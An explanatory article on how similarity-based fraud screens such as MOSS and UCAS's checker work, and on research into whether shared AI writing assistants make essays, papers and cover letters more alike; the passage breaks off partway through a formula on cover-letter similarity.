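# What happens to similarity-based fraud detection when language models make honest writing more alike

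## How does similarity-based fraud screening work?

Similarity-based fraud screening compares texts that different people present as independent work, and treats an unusually close resemblance as a sign of copying or fraud. Universities use it on essays and applications. Immigration agencies, auditors and research funders reason in the same way about the statements, reports and proposals they receive. A similarity screen flags texts whose resemblance to one another exceeds a set threshold, and each flagged pair or group is called a match.

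Institutions adopted these screens before large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could write fluent prose. Many honest people now draft, translate or polish their writing with the same few assistants. According to Times Higher Education's *More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount* (2026), Newcastle and Westminster universities have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their contracts with Turnitin, a plagiarism checker once used almost everywhere, amid questions about how it is adapting to AI.

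### What a match can mean

Suppose two applicants for the same nursing course, living at opposite ends of the country, send in personal statements with several nearly identical sentences about caring for a grandmother with dementia. One may have copied from the other. Or both may have used the same template, as many applicants in Britain did in 2007. *Holey clothes expose fakes* (Times Higher Education, 2007) reported that a check of about 50,000 applications, commissioned by the Universities and Colleges Admissions Service (UCAS), which handles UK undergraduate applications, found 234 applicants who all described burning a hole in their pyjamas at the age of eight. A paid writer who reuses material could also produce matching sentences. *Double trouble for the plagiarists* (Tes, 2007) reported that model statements were on sale at £25 for a pack of ten, and that agencies charged up to £150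 to write or rework a statement. These explanations are all versions of the fraud hypothesis, or common source, which is that one text came from the other or both came from the same template or paid writer.

There are innocent explanations too. The two applicants may each have typed their own notes into the same chatbot and asked for better English. This produces AI-assisted text, in which the content comes from a person and a language model produced or revised part of the wording. The applicants may also have had similar lives, since many nursing applicants have looked after a grandparent, and schools give their pupils similar advice about how to describe it. Legitimate convergence is resemblance that arises in these ways, from shared tools, instructions, translators or circumstances.

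The boundary between acceptable help and cheating is not always clear. The teacher who wrote the Tes article admitted to suggesting "overhauls, amendments, restructuring" to students, and wondered how different the agencies' help was from what schools already did for free. UCAS says universities could regard it as cheating if an applicant generates all or a large part of a statement with an AI tool such as ChatGPT and presents the words as their own.

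### Four ways to measure resemblance

The oldest and most literal approach counts shared runs of words. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, wanted to find near-duplicate pages on the web. The method first strips out formatting, capitals and punctuation, then cuts each document into every overlapping run of a fixed number of consecutive words. Broder calls each run a shingle. The resemblance of two documents A and B is the number of different shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles that occur in either:

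$$J(A,B)=\frac{|S(A)\cap S(B)|}{|S(A)\cup S(B)|}$$

Here S(A) is the set of shingles in A. Statisticians call this ratio the Jaccard index. It runs from 0, for texts that share no shingles, to 1, for texts with identical sets of shingles.

The invented sentences "I have loved chemistry since my first school experiment" and "I have loved physics since my first school experiment" each have nine words and therefore seven three-word shingles. They share four shingles ("I have loved", "since my first", "my first school" and "first school experiment") and contain ten different ones between them, so the Jaccard index is 4/10, or 0.4. Comparing single words instead raises the index to 8/10. Using five-word shingles lowers it to 1/9, because the changed word appears in four of the five shingles in each sentence. Longer shingles make accidental matches less likely, but they also make it easier for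 a copier to avoid detection by changing an occasional word.

Broder also defines containment, which divides the number of shared shingles by the number of shingles in one of the documents. This matters when someone copies a single paragraph into a long essay. The paragraph and the essay hardly resemble each other overall, but the containment of the paragraph in the essay is close to 1.

Comparing every pair of documents in full is too slow for a large collection, so practical systems keep a small sample from each document. A random sample can miss a copied passage. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, removed that risk for passages above a chosen length. Their example is a line of pop lyric, "A do run run run, a do run run". Without spaces and punctuation it has 21 letters, which give 17 overlapping runs of five letters. The program converts each run into a number, called a hash,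 and identical runs always get the same hash. It then slides a four-hash window along the sequence and keeps the smallest hash in each window. Neighboring windows often have the same smallest hash, so only five of the 17 are kept as the document's fingerprints.

If two documents share a passage of at least eight letters, both contain an identical window of four hashes. The program picks the same smallest hash from each copy, so it cannot miss the passage. It ignores any shared run shorter than five letters. Real settings are much larger. For a test on web pages, Schleimer and colleagues used runs of 50 characters and windows of 100 hashes.

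Winnowing is the algorithm behind MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity), a free service that many computer science departments use to check programming assignments. MOSS indexes the fingerprints in a whole class's work, ranks pairs of submissions by the number they share, and shows the instructor the largest matches with the common passages marked. Instructors can also submit the code they handed out, and MOSS then discards any match with it. The hard part is choosing the length of run. For each type of document, Schleimer and colleagues found a length at which the matches looked like copying, while a slightly shorter one produced many matches that were obviously coincidental. They based this on their own inspection of results, without formal experiments.

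A second family of measures compares sentences or vocabulary and tolerates small edits. If an applicant takes a sentence from an earlier statement and changes "city" to "town" and "fascinated" to "fascinating", a sentence matcher can still pair the two versions, even though the edits have changed many of the shingles. Copycatch, the software that UCAS adopted, shares its name and maker with a program that grew out of forensic linguistics. *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (Coulthard, 2004) describes the study behind that program. Three student essays that overlapped through copying had 72 different content words in common in their first 500 words. Three essays from the same batch, written without collusion, had 13 in common, most of them central to the topic. Later work found that the strongest evidence of copying was shared words that each text used only once, since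 words needed for the topic are usually repeated.

Embedding distance compares texts by meaning rather than wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a language model can compute one for a sentence or a whole statement. Texts with related meanings have embeddings that lie close together, so a screen can flag any pair whose distance falls below a threshold. SCAM, an earlier copy-detection system, did something similar with word counts. Embeddings can catch a thorough paraphrase that shares no three-word run with its source. They also place two honest accounts of a grandmother's dementia close together, because the accounts mean nearly the same thing, so a small embedding distance is weaker evidence of copying than a long identical passage.

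Stylometry measures writing habits, such as sentence length and the use of function words ("of", "which", "but"), to infer who wrote a text. Juola recommends it in *Detecting Contract Cheating via Stylometric Methods* for essays that students buy, because the hired writer composes new text and there may be no copied string to find. An investigator compares the suspect essay with the student's earlier writing, or checks whether one person wrote several customers' essays. The method needs a fair amount of text, and a personal statement is about 600 words long. Coulthard calls the "linguistic fingerprint" a misleading metaphor because even a very large sample holds only partial information about how a person uses language. An AI assistant that rewrites an applicant's sentences also alters the habits that stylometry measures.

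### How UCAS screens personal statements

UCAS runs one of the best-documented similarity screens and describes the procedure in *Similarity guidance for applicants*. The guidance covers the format in force since the 2026 admissions cycle, in which applicants answer three separate questions instead of writing one continuous statement. The overall limit is still 4,000 characters, and UCAS says the screening has not changed.

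The software compares each new statement with a library of earlier applicants' statements and samples that UCAS has collected from websites and other sources. UCAS then adds the new statement to the library. People who apply a second time may reuse their own text because the screen discounts matches with their earlier statements. The software skips common words such as "and" and "with", as well as some common terms from British teenage life, such as "football" and "Duke of Edinburgh" (a youth award scheme). This removes about half the words in a typical statement. The software also skips very short sentences.

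When a statement's similarity exceeds 30%, members of the UCAS Verification Team read it and decide whether to report it. An older UCAS guide, which still named the software as Copycatch, set the threshold at 10%. If the team reports a statement, the applicant and every university on the application receive a color-coded transcript. Red marks sentences that match the closest source, blue the next closest, then pink and brown. Grey marks sentences with no match. The transcript gives a date for each matched text, but UCAS warns that the date does not show which text is the original, since both may derive from something outside the library.

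UCAS leaves universities to decide what to do about flagged applications. Under Loughborough University's *Procedure for UCAS applications flagged by the Similarity Detection Service*, the university emails every flagged applicant about the seriousness of plagiarism and asks for a new statement if the similarity is above 45%. Applicants who supply one are considered in the normal way, while those who decline or do not reply lose their chance of a place there. Loughborough accepts that applicants compare statements with friends, take advice from parents and teachers, and look at templates, and that this may inadvertently trigger a flag.

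Other universities may simply reject the applicant. In a 2018 report on its checks, UCAS said that it opened its own fraud investigation only when a match came with some other problem, such as doubts about qualifications or a reference. Applicants cannot replace a statement in the UCAS system after submitting it. UCAS also does not expect there to be grounds for appealing a similarity report, because the report only points out resemblances to text that UCAS already holds. That is reasonable if the report is a description of two texts, but harder to defend if a university treats it as a finding of misconduct.

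### The independence assumption

According to UCAS's guidance, two statements picked at random will have very little or no similarity, so if two contain exactly the same sentence, one is very likely a copy of the other, or both writers copied a third source. Every similarity screen depends on the assumption that independent writers rarely produce closely similar text.

Coulthard gives the linguistic case for it. Each person builds up a vocabulary and a set of preferred word combinations over many years, and each added word in a sentence gives two writers another chance to diverge. To show how quickly they diverge, Coulthard searched Google for pieces of a sentence from disputed police records in an English criminal appeal. "I asked her" occurred 284,000 times and "I asked her if I could" 7,770 times. Adding "carry" cut the count to seven, and the full sentence, "I asked her if I could carry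 her bags", did not occur, even though its wording is ordinary.

The assumption is weaker where the task leaves little room for choice. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) cites an analysis by Hicks and colleagues of programming exercises with solutions of about ten lines. On some exercises, MOSS flagged 93% of the submissions as similar, with no evidence of cheating, because the best solutions all had the same structure. A personal statement allows far more variety than a ten-line program, but the example shows that how well the assumption holds depends on the task and on who is writing.

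Before language models arrived, no one had measured very carefully how likely texts were to match by coincidence. Coulthard knew of no wrongful finding in a plagiarism case. But he conceded that, of the tests American courts apply to expert evidence, the error rate was perhaps the hardest to meet, and he challenged other researchers to establish that rate.

A shared assistant undermines one step in UCAS's reasoning. If a chatbot gives two strangers the same sentence about their grandmothers, the screen correctly detects a common origin, but it no longer follows that either applicant took another person's story. How often this happens depends on how much the assistants' output varies. In a small trial in *PasteTrace* (McDonald, Robertson and Peruma, 2025), two students asked ChatGPT for a program to draw the same kind of fractal and submitted the answers unaltered, and the two programs were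 still distinct. Two programs are weak evidence either way, but they show that a shared tool does not guarantee a match.

### AI-text detectors and provenance records

Similarity screens differ from AI-text detectors, though people often confuse them. A detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote it, without comparing applicants with one another. A chatbot's essay that resembles nothing in the library will pass a similarity screen, but a detector may flag it. Only the similarity screen should flag a human-written essay copied word for word from a friend. Both tools also differ from provenance records, which are evidence of how a text was produced, such as a watermark, a version history or a signed log. PasteTrace, for example, is a code editor that logs everything a student types, cuts or pastes. If two students each typed out the same ten-line solution,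 MOSS would match them, but their logs would show two separate pieces of work.

### Error rates

The false positive rate of a screen is the share of innocent texts or pairs of texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts or pairs that are fraudulent. The base rate is the share of all texts that are fraudulent. A screen with a low false positive rate can still have low precision, though people easily confuse the two. When the base rate is low, innocent texts far outnumber fraudulent ones, so a small percentage of them can account for most of the flags. If all the students in the programming exercise were honest, the false positive rate was 93% and the precision was zero.

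Developers of screens sometimes use "false positive" in a different sense. Schleimer and colleagues write that users have never reported a false positive from MOSS, but they mean a hash collision, in which the program reports shared text that is not there. Flagging two honest students who wrote identical code would be a false positive under the definition above, but not under theirs.

Calculating precision also requires someone to find out which flagged cases were actually fraudulent and record the results. In 2018 UCAS had no records of why universities rejected applicants, so it could not tell how many were rejected because of a match, let alone how many of those had copied anything.

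## Does writing with the same AI assistants make texts more alike?

Writing with the same AI assistants makes texts more alike, but the evidence is much stronger for style and organization than for exact wording. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of texts across a population of writers, and it can affect wording, style, structure or ideas. Experiments in which a model rewrites every text overstate how much more alike texts become when people choose how much help to take.

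A change that affects everyone is not enough. If an assistant added five commas to every personal statement, the statements would still differ from one another in their number of commas exactly as much as before. Texts become more alike only if the assistant closes the gaps between them, for instance by moving each one part of the way toward a common target. Let x be a text's score on some feature, such as average sentence length, t the target, and λ the fraction of the distance that the assistant covers. The new score is

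$$x' = x + \lambda\,(t - x)$$

and the variance across writers (the average squared distance from the mean) becomes (1 − λ)² times what it was. An assistant that moves every text halfway to the target removes three quarters of the variance. Some studies of AI-assisted writing show only a common shift, which is weaker evidence of homogenization.

### Why assistants pull writers in the same direction

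Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which teaches it common patterns better than rare ones. They then have raters compare possible answers and train the model further to make the kind of answer raters prefer more likely. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) review research on both stages in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* and conclude that each favors typical expression over unusual expression. For example, if raters slightly prefer one way of opening a cover letter to four others that are nearly as good, the model may use that opening for almost everyone who asks.

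An early experiment by Padmakumar and He (2023) fits this account. As *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) describes it, people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base language model, or with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were more similar across authors and less varied in vocabulary and content.

The user's instructions matter too. A request such as "please improve this essay" leaves nearly every decision about style to the model. Inoshita and colleagues call this the most common way students use an assistant, although they did not measure this. More specific instructions help somewhat. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal narratives, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rewrote each story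 three times, with instructions to improve it, to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the stylistic changes by 32%. The remaining changes were still fairly large, and most went in the same direction as they did without that request.

Van Nuenen tracked 13 markers of style in stories revised by three models from different companies. When the instruction was simply to improve the story, all three models changed each marker in the same direction. Contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer, while words became longer and commas more frequent. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The size of the changes varied, and the average change with Gemini was more than twice that with GPT-5.4. Van Nuenen picked the markers from earlier research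 on style, so the agreement may not extend to every feature of the writing.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani point out that hundreds of millions of people now rely on the same few AI assistants. They also describe a feedback loop in which text written with these assistants influences how people write and enters the training data for later models.

### Wording

Certain words spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers, going back to 1982, from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Of 17 words and phrases that earlier researchers had linked to AI-assisted writing, eleven were more than twice as common in 2024 as in 2021 and 2022. "Delve", for example, rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024. The rise was almost as large in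 papers that did not discuss language models, so it did not come mainly from authors quoting chatbots.

By 2026 "delve" had fallen back to 0.06, and only six of the 17 items were still at double their earlier rate. "Underscore" had kept rising. Geng and Trotta, cited by Kosch and colleagues, found that several such words dropped sharply in early 2024, once people knew them as signs of AI. Some authors probably now delete these words, and newer models may also produce them less often. Word counts alone cannot separate the two explanations.

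Texts can share fashionable words without sharing sentences. Kosch and colleagues also measured shared phrasing, which is closer to what a shingle-based similarity screen counts. They drew 25 papers from each year, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated the share of distinct four-word sequences that appeared in at least two papers. They averaged the result over 60 random draws. From 2009 to 2020 the share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41%. It was slightly higher in each of the next five years, reaching 0.45% in 2025, before returning to 0.39% in 2026.

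This pattern is hard to attribute to AI. The rise began three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT for their submissions, and the share fell back in the year when use was presumably highest. Boilerplate can also easily distort the measure. In an earlier version of the calculation, the most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's permission notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 sampled papers.

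Texts can become more alike even as the vocabulary within each one becomes more varied. Kosch and colleagues treat more varied vocabulary within papers as a second piece of evidence against homogenization. On a standard measure of how far a text runs before its words start to repeat, papers from 2024 to 2026 scored 18.9% higher than those from the three years before. But van Nuenen found that AI rewriting raised the same measure by 53%, even as the rewritten stories became more alike in style. An assistant that replaces repeated words with synonyms can enrich every writer's vocabulary, but it may well give them all the same synonyms.

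### Style

The largest study of style is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), which covers more than 880,000 texts and appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The observational part uses short stories from Reddit, articles from the American local news site Patch, and abstracts of computer science preprints, all from 2018 onward. The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated how much the scores varied each month.

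After ChatGPT's release, the variance trended downward in all three collections. Among the preprints, it had already been falling and then fell faster. The researchers also used an AI-text detector to estimate the share of each month's texts that came from a language model. That share helped predict later changes in variance for Reddit and the preprints but not for Patch. Evidence based on timing is easy to overinterpret. For Reddit, the statistical model used the previous 20 months to predict each month's variance, and there were only 83 months of data.

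In a more direct test, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They gave the models neutral instructions, such as to rephrase a text or correct its grammar. They reported that variance fell by 21 to 50%, with some exceptions. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, for example, variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. All three models are now several generations old.

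Van Nuenen's experiment suggests that newer models have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the variance of 45 out of 58 stylistic features, while GPT-5.4 reduced the variance of 60% of the features and Gemini 3.1 Pro of 74%. The median reduction for Claude was 26%. Because variance is a squared quantity, a reduction of that size shrinks the typical distance from the average by only 14%. When van Nuenen combined all the features, the Claude rewrites were on average 9% closer to the center of their group than the original stories were to the center of theirs.

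Style also carries information about the writer, and rewriting removes some of it. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on texts by people whose age, gender, politics or personality they knew from other sources, then tested the classifiers on rewritten versions. The classifiers' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For gender it fell from 0.69 to 0.62, where random guessing would score about 0.50. In the original texts, women used more negative emotion words than men, and rewriting largely removed this difference, but more neurotic people still tended to use such words. When the classifiers misjudged rewritten texts, they more often labelled the writers as older, male or Democrats.

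Identifying which text a rewrite came from is much harder. Van Nuenen tested whether stylistic measurements could match each rewritten story to its original among the 300. The matches were correct for 14.3% of the GPT-5.4 rewrites, 1.7% of the Claude rewrites and 1.0% of the Gemini rewrites, compared with 0.3% expected by chance. The stories averaged only 244 words, and the experiment included no human revisions for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty is specific to AI rewriting.

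### Traces of a writer's native language

People who write in a second language often carry over habits from their first. For example, Japanese, Chinese and Korean have no articles, and researchers who speak them have tended to use fewer in English. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) investigated whether such traces are fading. They trained two language models to guess an author's native language from a research paper's abstract, then tested them on computational linguistics papers. The test set had 50 papers for each of eight groups, including American and British English, in each of three periods.

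Random guessing would be right one time in eight. The more accurate model was right 72.8% of the time for papers up to 2015, 65.0% for 2016 to 2022, and 63.3% for 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, in the years after Google introduced neural machine translation. Neither model's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount between the second and third periods, but a small drop could easily go undetected with 400 papers per period.

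The averages combine languages with very different results. For the same model, the F1 score for Japanese fell from 0.76 to 0.46 over the three periods, while the score for Chinese fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may rely on Chinese assistants, which could normalize English differently. They call this speculative because they do not know which tools the researchers used. They also had to infer native languages from names and affiliations.

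Utami and Sasano then had language models rewrite the abstracts, which had a larger effect than the passage of time. On the papers up to 2015, rewriting by GPT-4o cut one classifier's F1 score from 0.73 to 0.46 and the other's from 0.72 to 0.53. Utami and Sasano caution that these results are an upper bound on the effect in practice. Not every researcher uses an assistant, and those who do probably use it on selected passages rather than the whole abstract. The same caution applies to the rewriting experiments by Sourati and colleagues and by van Nuenen.

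### Structure

Inoshita and colleagues studied how 6,875 essays were organized. Students wrote only 1,375 of them, on car-free cities or the US Electoral College. GPT-5-mini wrote another 1,375 from the assignment alone and produced the remaining 4,125 by rewriting every student essay three times, each under a different instruction. No student worked with the model or decided which changes to keep. A second model, GPT-5, then scored all the essays for features such as cohesion, or how clearly the sentences and paragraphs connect.

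The table shows how rewriting changed the variance of each score across the essays. Negative numbers mean that the essays became more alike.

| Feature scored by GPT-5 | "Improve" the essay | Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | Rewrite it "in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of organization | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
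| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Inoshita and colleagues summarize the loss of variance in cohesion as 70 to 78%, slightly narrower than the range in their detailed results. When simply asked to improve the student essays, the model raised the average cohesion of the least cohesive third from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and that of the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12. The gap between the two groups shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05. In terms of the formula above, the model moved the essays almost all the way to a common target.

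Some of this convergence may come from the scoring. If GPT-5 gives a score of about 4 to any fluent and well-connected essay, its scores won't reflect differences between such essays, even ones a human reader would notice. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5 score every essay three times and found the results stable, but stable scores can still miss such differences.

The table also contains some of the best evidence that convergence depends on how people use the tools. GPT-5-mini reduced the variance in depth of argument by about half when given a vague request, but nearly doubled it on the same essays when given specific instructions about the argument. The range of viewpoints and the movement between abstract and concrete became more varied under almost every instruction, although the 4% rise in the middle column is too small to distinguish from no change. However, a wider spread of scores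 does not necessarily mean more variety in what the essays argue, because a thousand essays could all gain the same counterargument and still differ in how deeply they develop it.

### Ideas and meaning

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without it. Of those with access, 28 used the model lightly or refused to let it write anything, and 27 relied on it heavily.

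The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users than in the group without access. Heavy users also drew more on statistics and expert opinion, while people who wrote unaided were more likely to argue from personal experience. When Abdulhai and colleagues plotted embeddings of the essays, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the others. But participants chose how much to use the model, so the random assignment does not make this a fair comparison. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let a chatbot write the essay.

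A second experiment, by Abdulhai and colleagues, avoids that problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision, and asked three language models to revise the same first drafts using the same feedback. The students changed the meaning of their essays slightly, in many different directions, while the models changed it more and mostly in the same direction. This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", which Claude Haiku's grammar correction changed to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

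These results seem to contradict Sourati and colleagues, who concluded that rewriting preserves a text's core content. They compared the embedding of each original with that of its rewritten version and found similarity scores above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, in 87% of cases. The conclusions differ mostly because the two groups judged the changes by different standards. In Van Nuenen's experiment, which used an embedding model that Abdulhai and colleagues also used, rewritten stories had an average similarity to their originals of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, whereas random pairs of texts scored 0.22. The assistant therefore changes very little compared with the distance between unrelated texts. Abdulhai and colleagues compared its changes with those people make when revising their own drafts, and by that standard it changes a lot.

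A text can also change its opinion and still get a high similarity score. An essay that switches from opposing self-driving cars to supporting them keeps its subject, its examples and most of its vocabulary, so its embedding may hardly change. Abdulhai and colleagues checked for such changes separately, by having a language model classify the position that each essay about money took and by reading examples of the edits. They also sometimes asked the models to complete or expand an essay, which caused the largest shifts, while Sourati and colleagues asked for polishing. The studies suggest that an assistant usually keeps what a text is about but can change what the writer concludes.

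It is less certain whether this makes the writers' ideas more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edits tended to push essays toward support for self-driving cars. This would bring skeptics closer to enthusiasts if the skeptics' essays moved further, but if all the essays moved equally, they would remain as far apart as they started.

### From experiments to ordinary use

When people can choose how much help to take from a model, many take much less than in the rewriting experiments. In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, about half of the participants with access to the model generated little or no text with it, and their essays varied about as much as those written without it. A real population includes people who write alone, people who ask for advice, and people who hand over the whole task. The last group's texts may be very similar to each other while the population's texts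 as a whole stay varied. The whole could even become more varied for a time, because the heavily assisted texts differ so much from the rest.

The style of CHI papers has also changed without becoming clearly more uniform. Kosch and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a paper appeared before or after the start of 2024 using only function words, which carry almost no information about the topic. Given one paper from each period, it would identify the later one about 86% of the time. With the dividing line at 2014, the figure was only 58%, so writing changed unusually fast in the recent period. Yet the papers did not share noticeably more phrases than before. AI is not the only possible cause of the change. The vocabulary began to shift between 2021 and 2023, the conference replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, and it has since more than doubled in size.

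Sourati and colleagues did find convergence in computer science, but they measured the complexity of abstracts, whereas Kosch and colleagues measured shared phrases in whole papers. Abstracts are short and heavily edited, and an author can paste a whole one into a chatbot at once. Admissions essays are also short, and thousands of applicants answer the same question, so they may be more like abstracts than 20-page papers in how much they converge.

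## Are applications, grant proposals and official documents converging?

Applicants and researchers have adopted AI assistants quickly, but there is less evidence that their documents have become more alike. The best evidence concerns ideas. US college admissions essays have become less varied in content since ChatGPT's release, and grant proposals that show more signs of AI use are more similar to projects that the same agency recently funded. Studies of cover letters and press releases mostly measure other things, such as how many writers use the tools, which doesn't establish similarity because people can use the same tool and still write differently.

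### AI use in admissions essays

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyzes 7,462 applications that a US public policy master's program received from 2020 to 2025. Applicants wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words each. They had to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI.

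The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector. They flagged an essay only if GPTZero classified it with high confidence as mostly AI-written. They repeated the analysis with a second detector, Pangram. The table shows the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

| Year of application | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
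| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 17.4% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 35.3% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 45.9% |

The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so nearly all the flags in the first three years must be mistakes. Those mistakes were too few to explain the later rise, but the two detectors gave different results, so the exact level is uncertain. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic applicants.

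The essays also got better. Isley and colleagues had a language model score them on seven qualities and weighted the scores to match ratings by the program's own admissions staff. Most of the improvement was in grammar, style and clarity, where international applicants had gained about twice as much as domestic applicants by 2025.

Even so, the program admitted a smaller share of the applicants who used AI. In 2023 and 2024, each flagged essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission. That gap shrank to 1.5 points after the researchers adjusted for about 400 characteristics, such as grades, test scores and recommendation letters, so most of it reflected other differences between applicants. Applicants who used AI had 2.3 flagged essays on average, which puts their adjusted chance of admission about 3.5 points lower. The adjustment may have missed some differences.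 The researchers left out the 2025 decisions because the program had overhauled its admissions process after seeing their early results.

The program did not use detectors, so any penalty must have come from the people reading the essays. To see what readers notice, Isley and colleagues gave five admissions staff up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given one AI-written and one human essay, the staff would find the AI-written one more suspicious about 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.70), compared with 50% for guessing. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays that the staff thought were more likely AI than human.

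The staff gave lower marks to essays they suspected were written with AI, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for GPTZero's result. That result made no detectable difference to the marks. So an honest applicant whose essay sounds like a chatbot's may lose marks just as an AI user does.

This study measures AI use and the penalty for it, but not whether applicants' essays resemble one another. GPTZero could flag an essay about water policy and another about prison reform that share only a few habits of style. The results also come from a program that prohibited AI. Where the rules allow it, more applicants may use it and readers may mind less.

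Other studies of admissions also find rising use, but they count different things. Hagemann (2026), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, used GPTZero on personal statements sent to one US medical school. The detector rated 12.3% of them as more likely than not to involve AI in the 2023–24 cycle, compared with 2.7% two years earlier. The later figure is close to the 9.0% of individual essays that GPTZero flagged in the public policy program in 2023. The share of applicants flagged there was much higher because each applicant wrote several essays.

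The medical schools' shared application service also banned AI-written essays, but Hagemann found that the detector's score did not predict who got an interview or a place. An admissions penalty may therefore depend on the program and its readers. The Hechinger Report describes a less formal check in which staff at Scholarships360, a scholarship listing site, ran almost 1,000 essays for one award through GPTZero, which flagged about 42% of them as likely AI-assisted.

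### Do admissions essays resemble one another more?

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) come closer to this question in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, which covers 81,663 applications to a selective US university from the 2019–20 to the 2023–24 cycle. At first, essays by applicants who qualified for a fee waiver because of financial need differed from other applicants' essays in average word length, variety of vocabulary and complexity. These differences narrowed over the period, fastest after 2023, and had largely disappeared by 2024. Differences between the essays of admitted and rejected applicants shrank in the same way.

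This is convergence between group averages, which is weak evidence that any two applicants' essays are becoming more alike. If the poorer group's average word length rises to match the richer group's, essays within each group can still vary as much as before. The gap also began narrowing before ChatGPT, so AI cannot account for all of it.

Lee and colleagues estimated from word patterns that AI-generated text made up about 10% of the average fee-waiver applicant's essay in 2024, and 8% of the average essay by other applicants. The same method had given 3 to 5% in the years before applicants could have used ChatGPT, so the rise is more informative than the level. AI use also seemed to hurt poorer applicants' chances more. Among applicants with similar credentials, an essay at the researchers' threshold for high use was associated with 22% lower odds of admission for fee-waiver applicants and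 11% lower odds for the rest.

More direct evidence comes from *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, in which Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements from before and after ChatGPT's release, by 372,793 applicants in total. The later essays used a wider variety of words, but their ideas varied less, both between sentences in the same essay and between essays. Another version of the study, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, reports that the essays came from four US universities and that the shifts were especially large among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities.

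Comparing earlier and later years can also pick up changes unrelated to AI. Lee and colleagues point out that recovery from the pandemic and the Supreme Court's ruling on race in admissions fell in the same period, and either could have changed what applicants wrote about. But Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments in which AI use produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied ideas. That pattern also fits van Nuenen's finding that rewriting enriched the vocabulary of stories while making their style more alike.

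This combination probably affects screens that compare embeddings more than those that count shared runs of words. Human readers may not notice it. Raters judged the later essays more creative, even when they considered many together.

A screen flags only the closest pairs of essays, so an institution cannot predict from lower average variety how many it will flag. Essays could drift toward common themes without producing any more near-duplicates.

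### Cover letters

The best evidence on job applications comes from Freelancer.com, a platform where freelancers bid on short projects. In April 2023 it gave paying members a tool that wrote a cover letter for a job post with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analyzed 5.8 million bids in two popular categories of work from January to September 2023. After the launch, freelancers used the tool for 16.8% of bids, and they sent most of its letters with little or no editing.

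The researchers measured how closely each letter matched the job post. They gave each word a higher weight if it was frequent in the text and rare elsewhere, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. This score runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical proportions. Before the launch, letters by freelancers who later had access to the tool averaged 0.11. Using the tool raised the score by about 0.18. Freelancers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most from access.

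It is tempting to conclude that the letters became more like one another, but they could all move closer to the job post and still differ in everything else. Suppose two letters for the same job each have a similarity of c to the post. Their similarity to each other is

$$s = c^2 + (1-c^2)\,r$$

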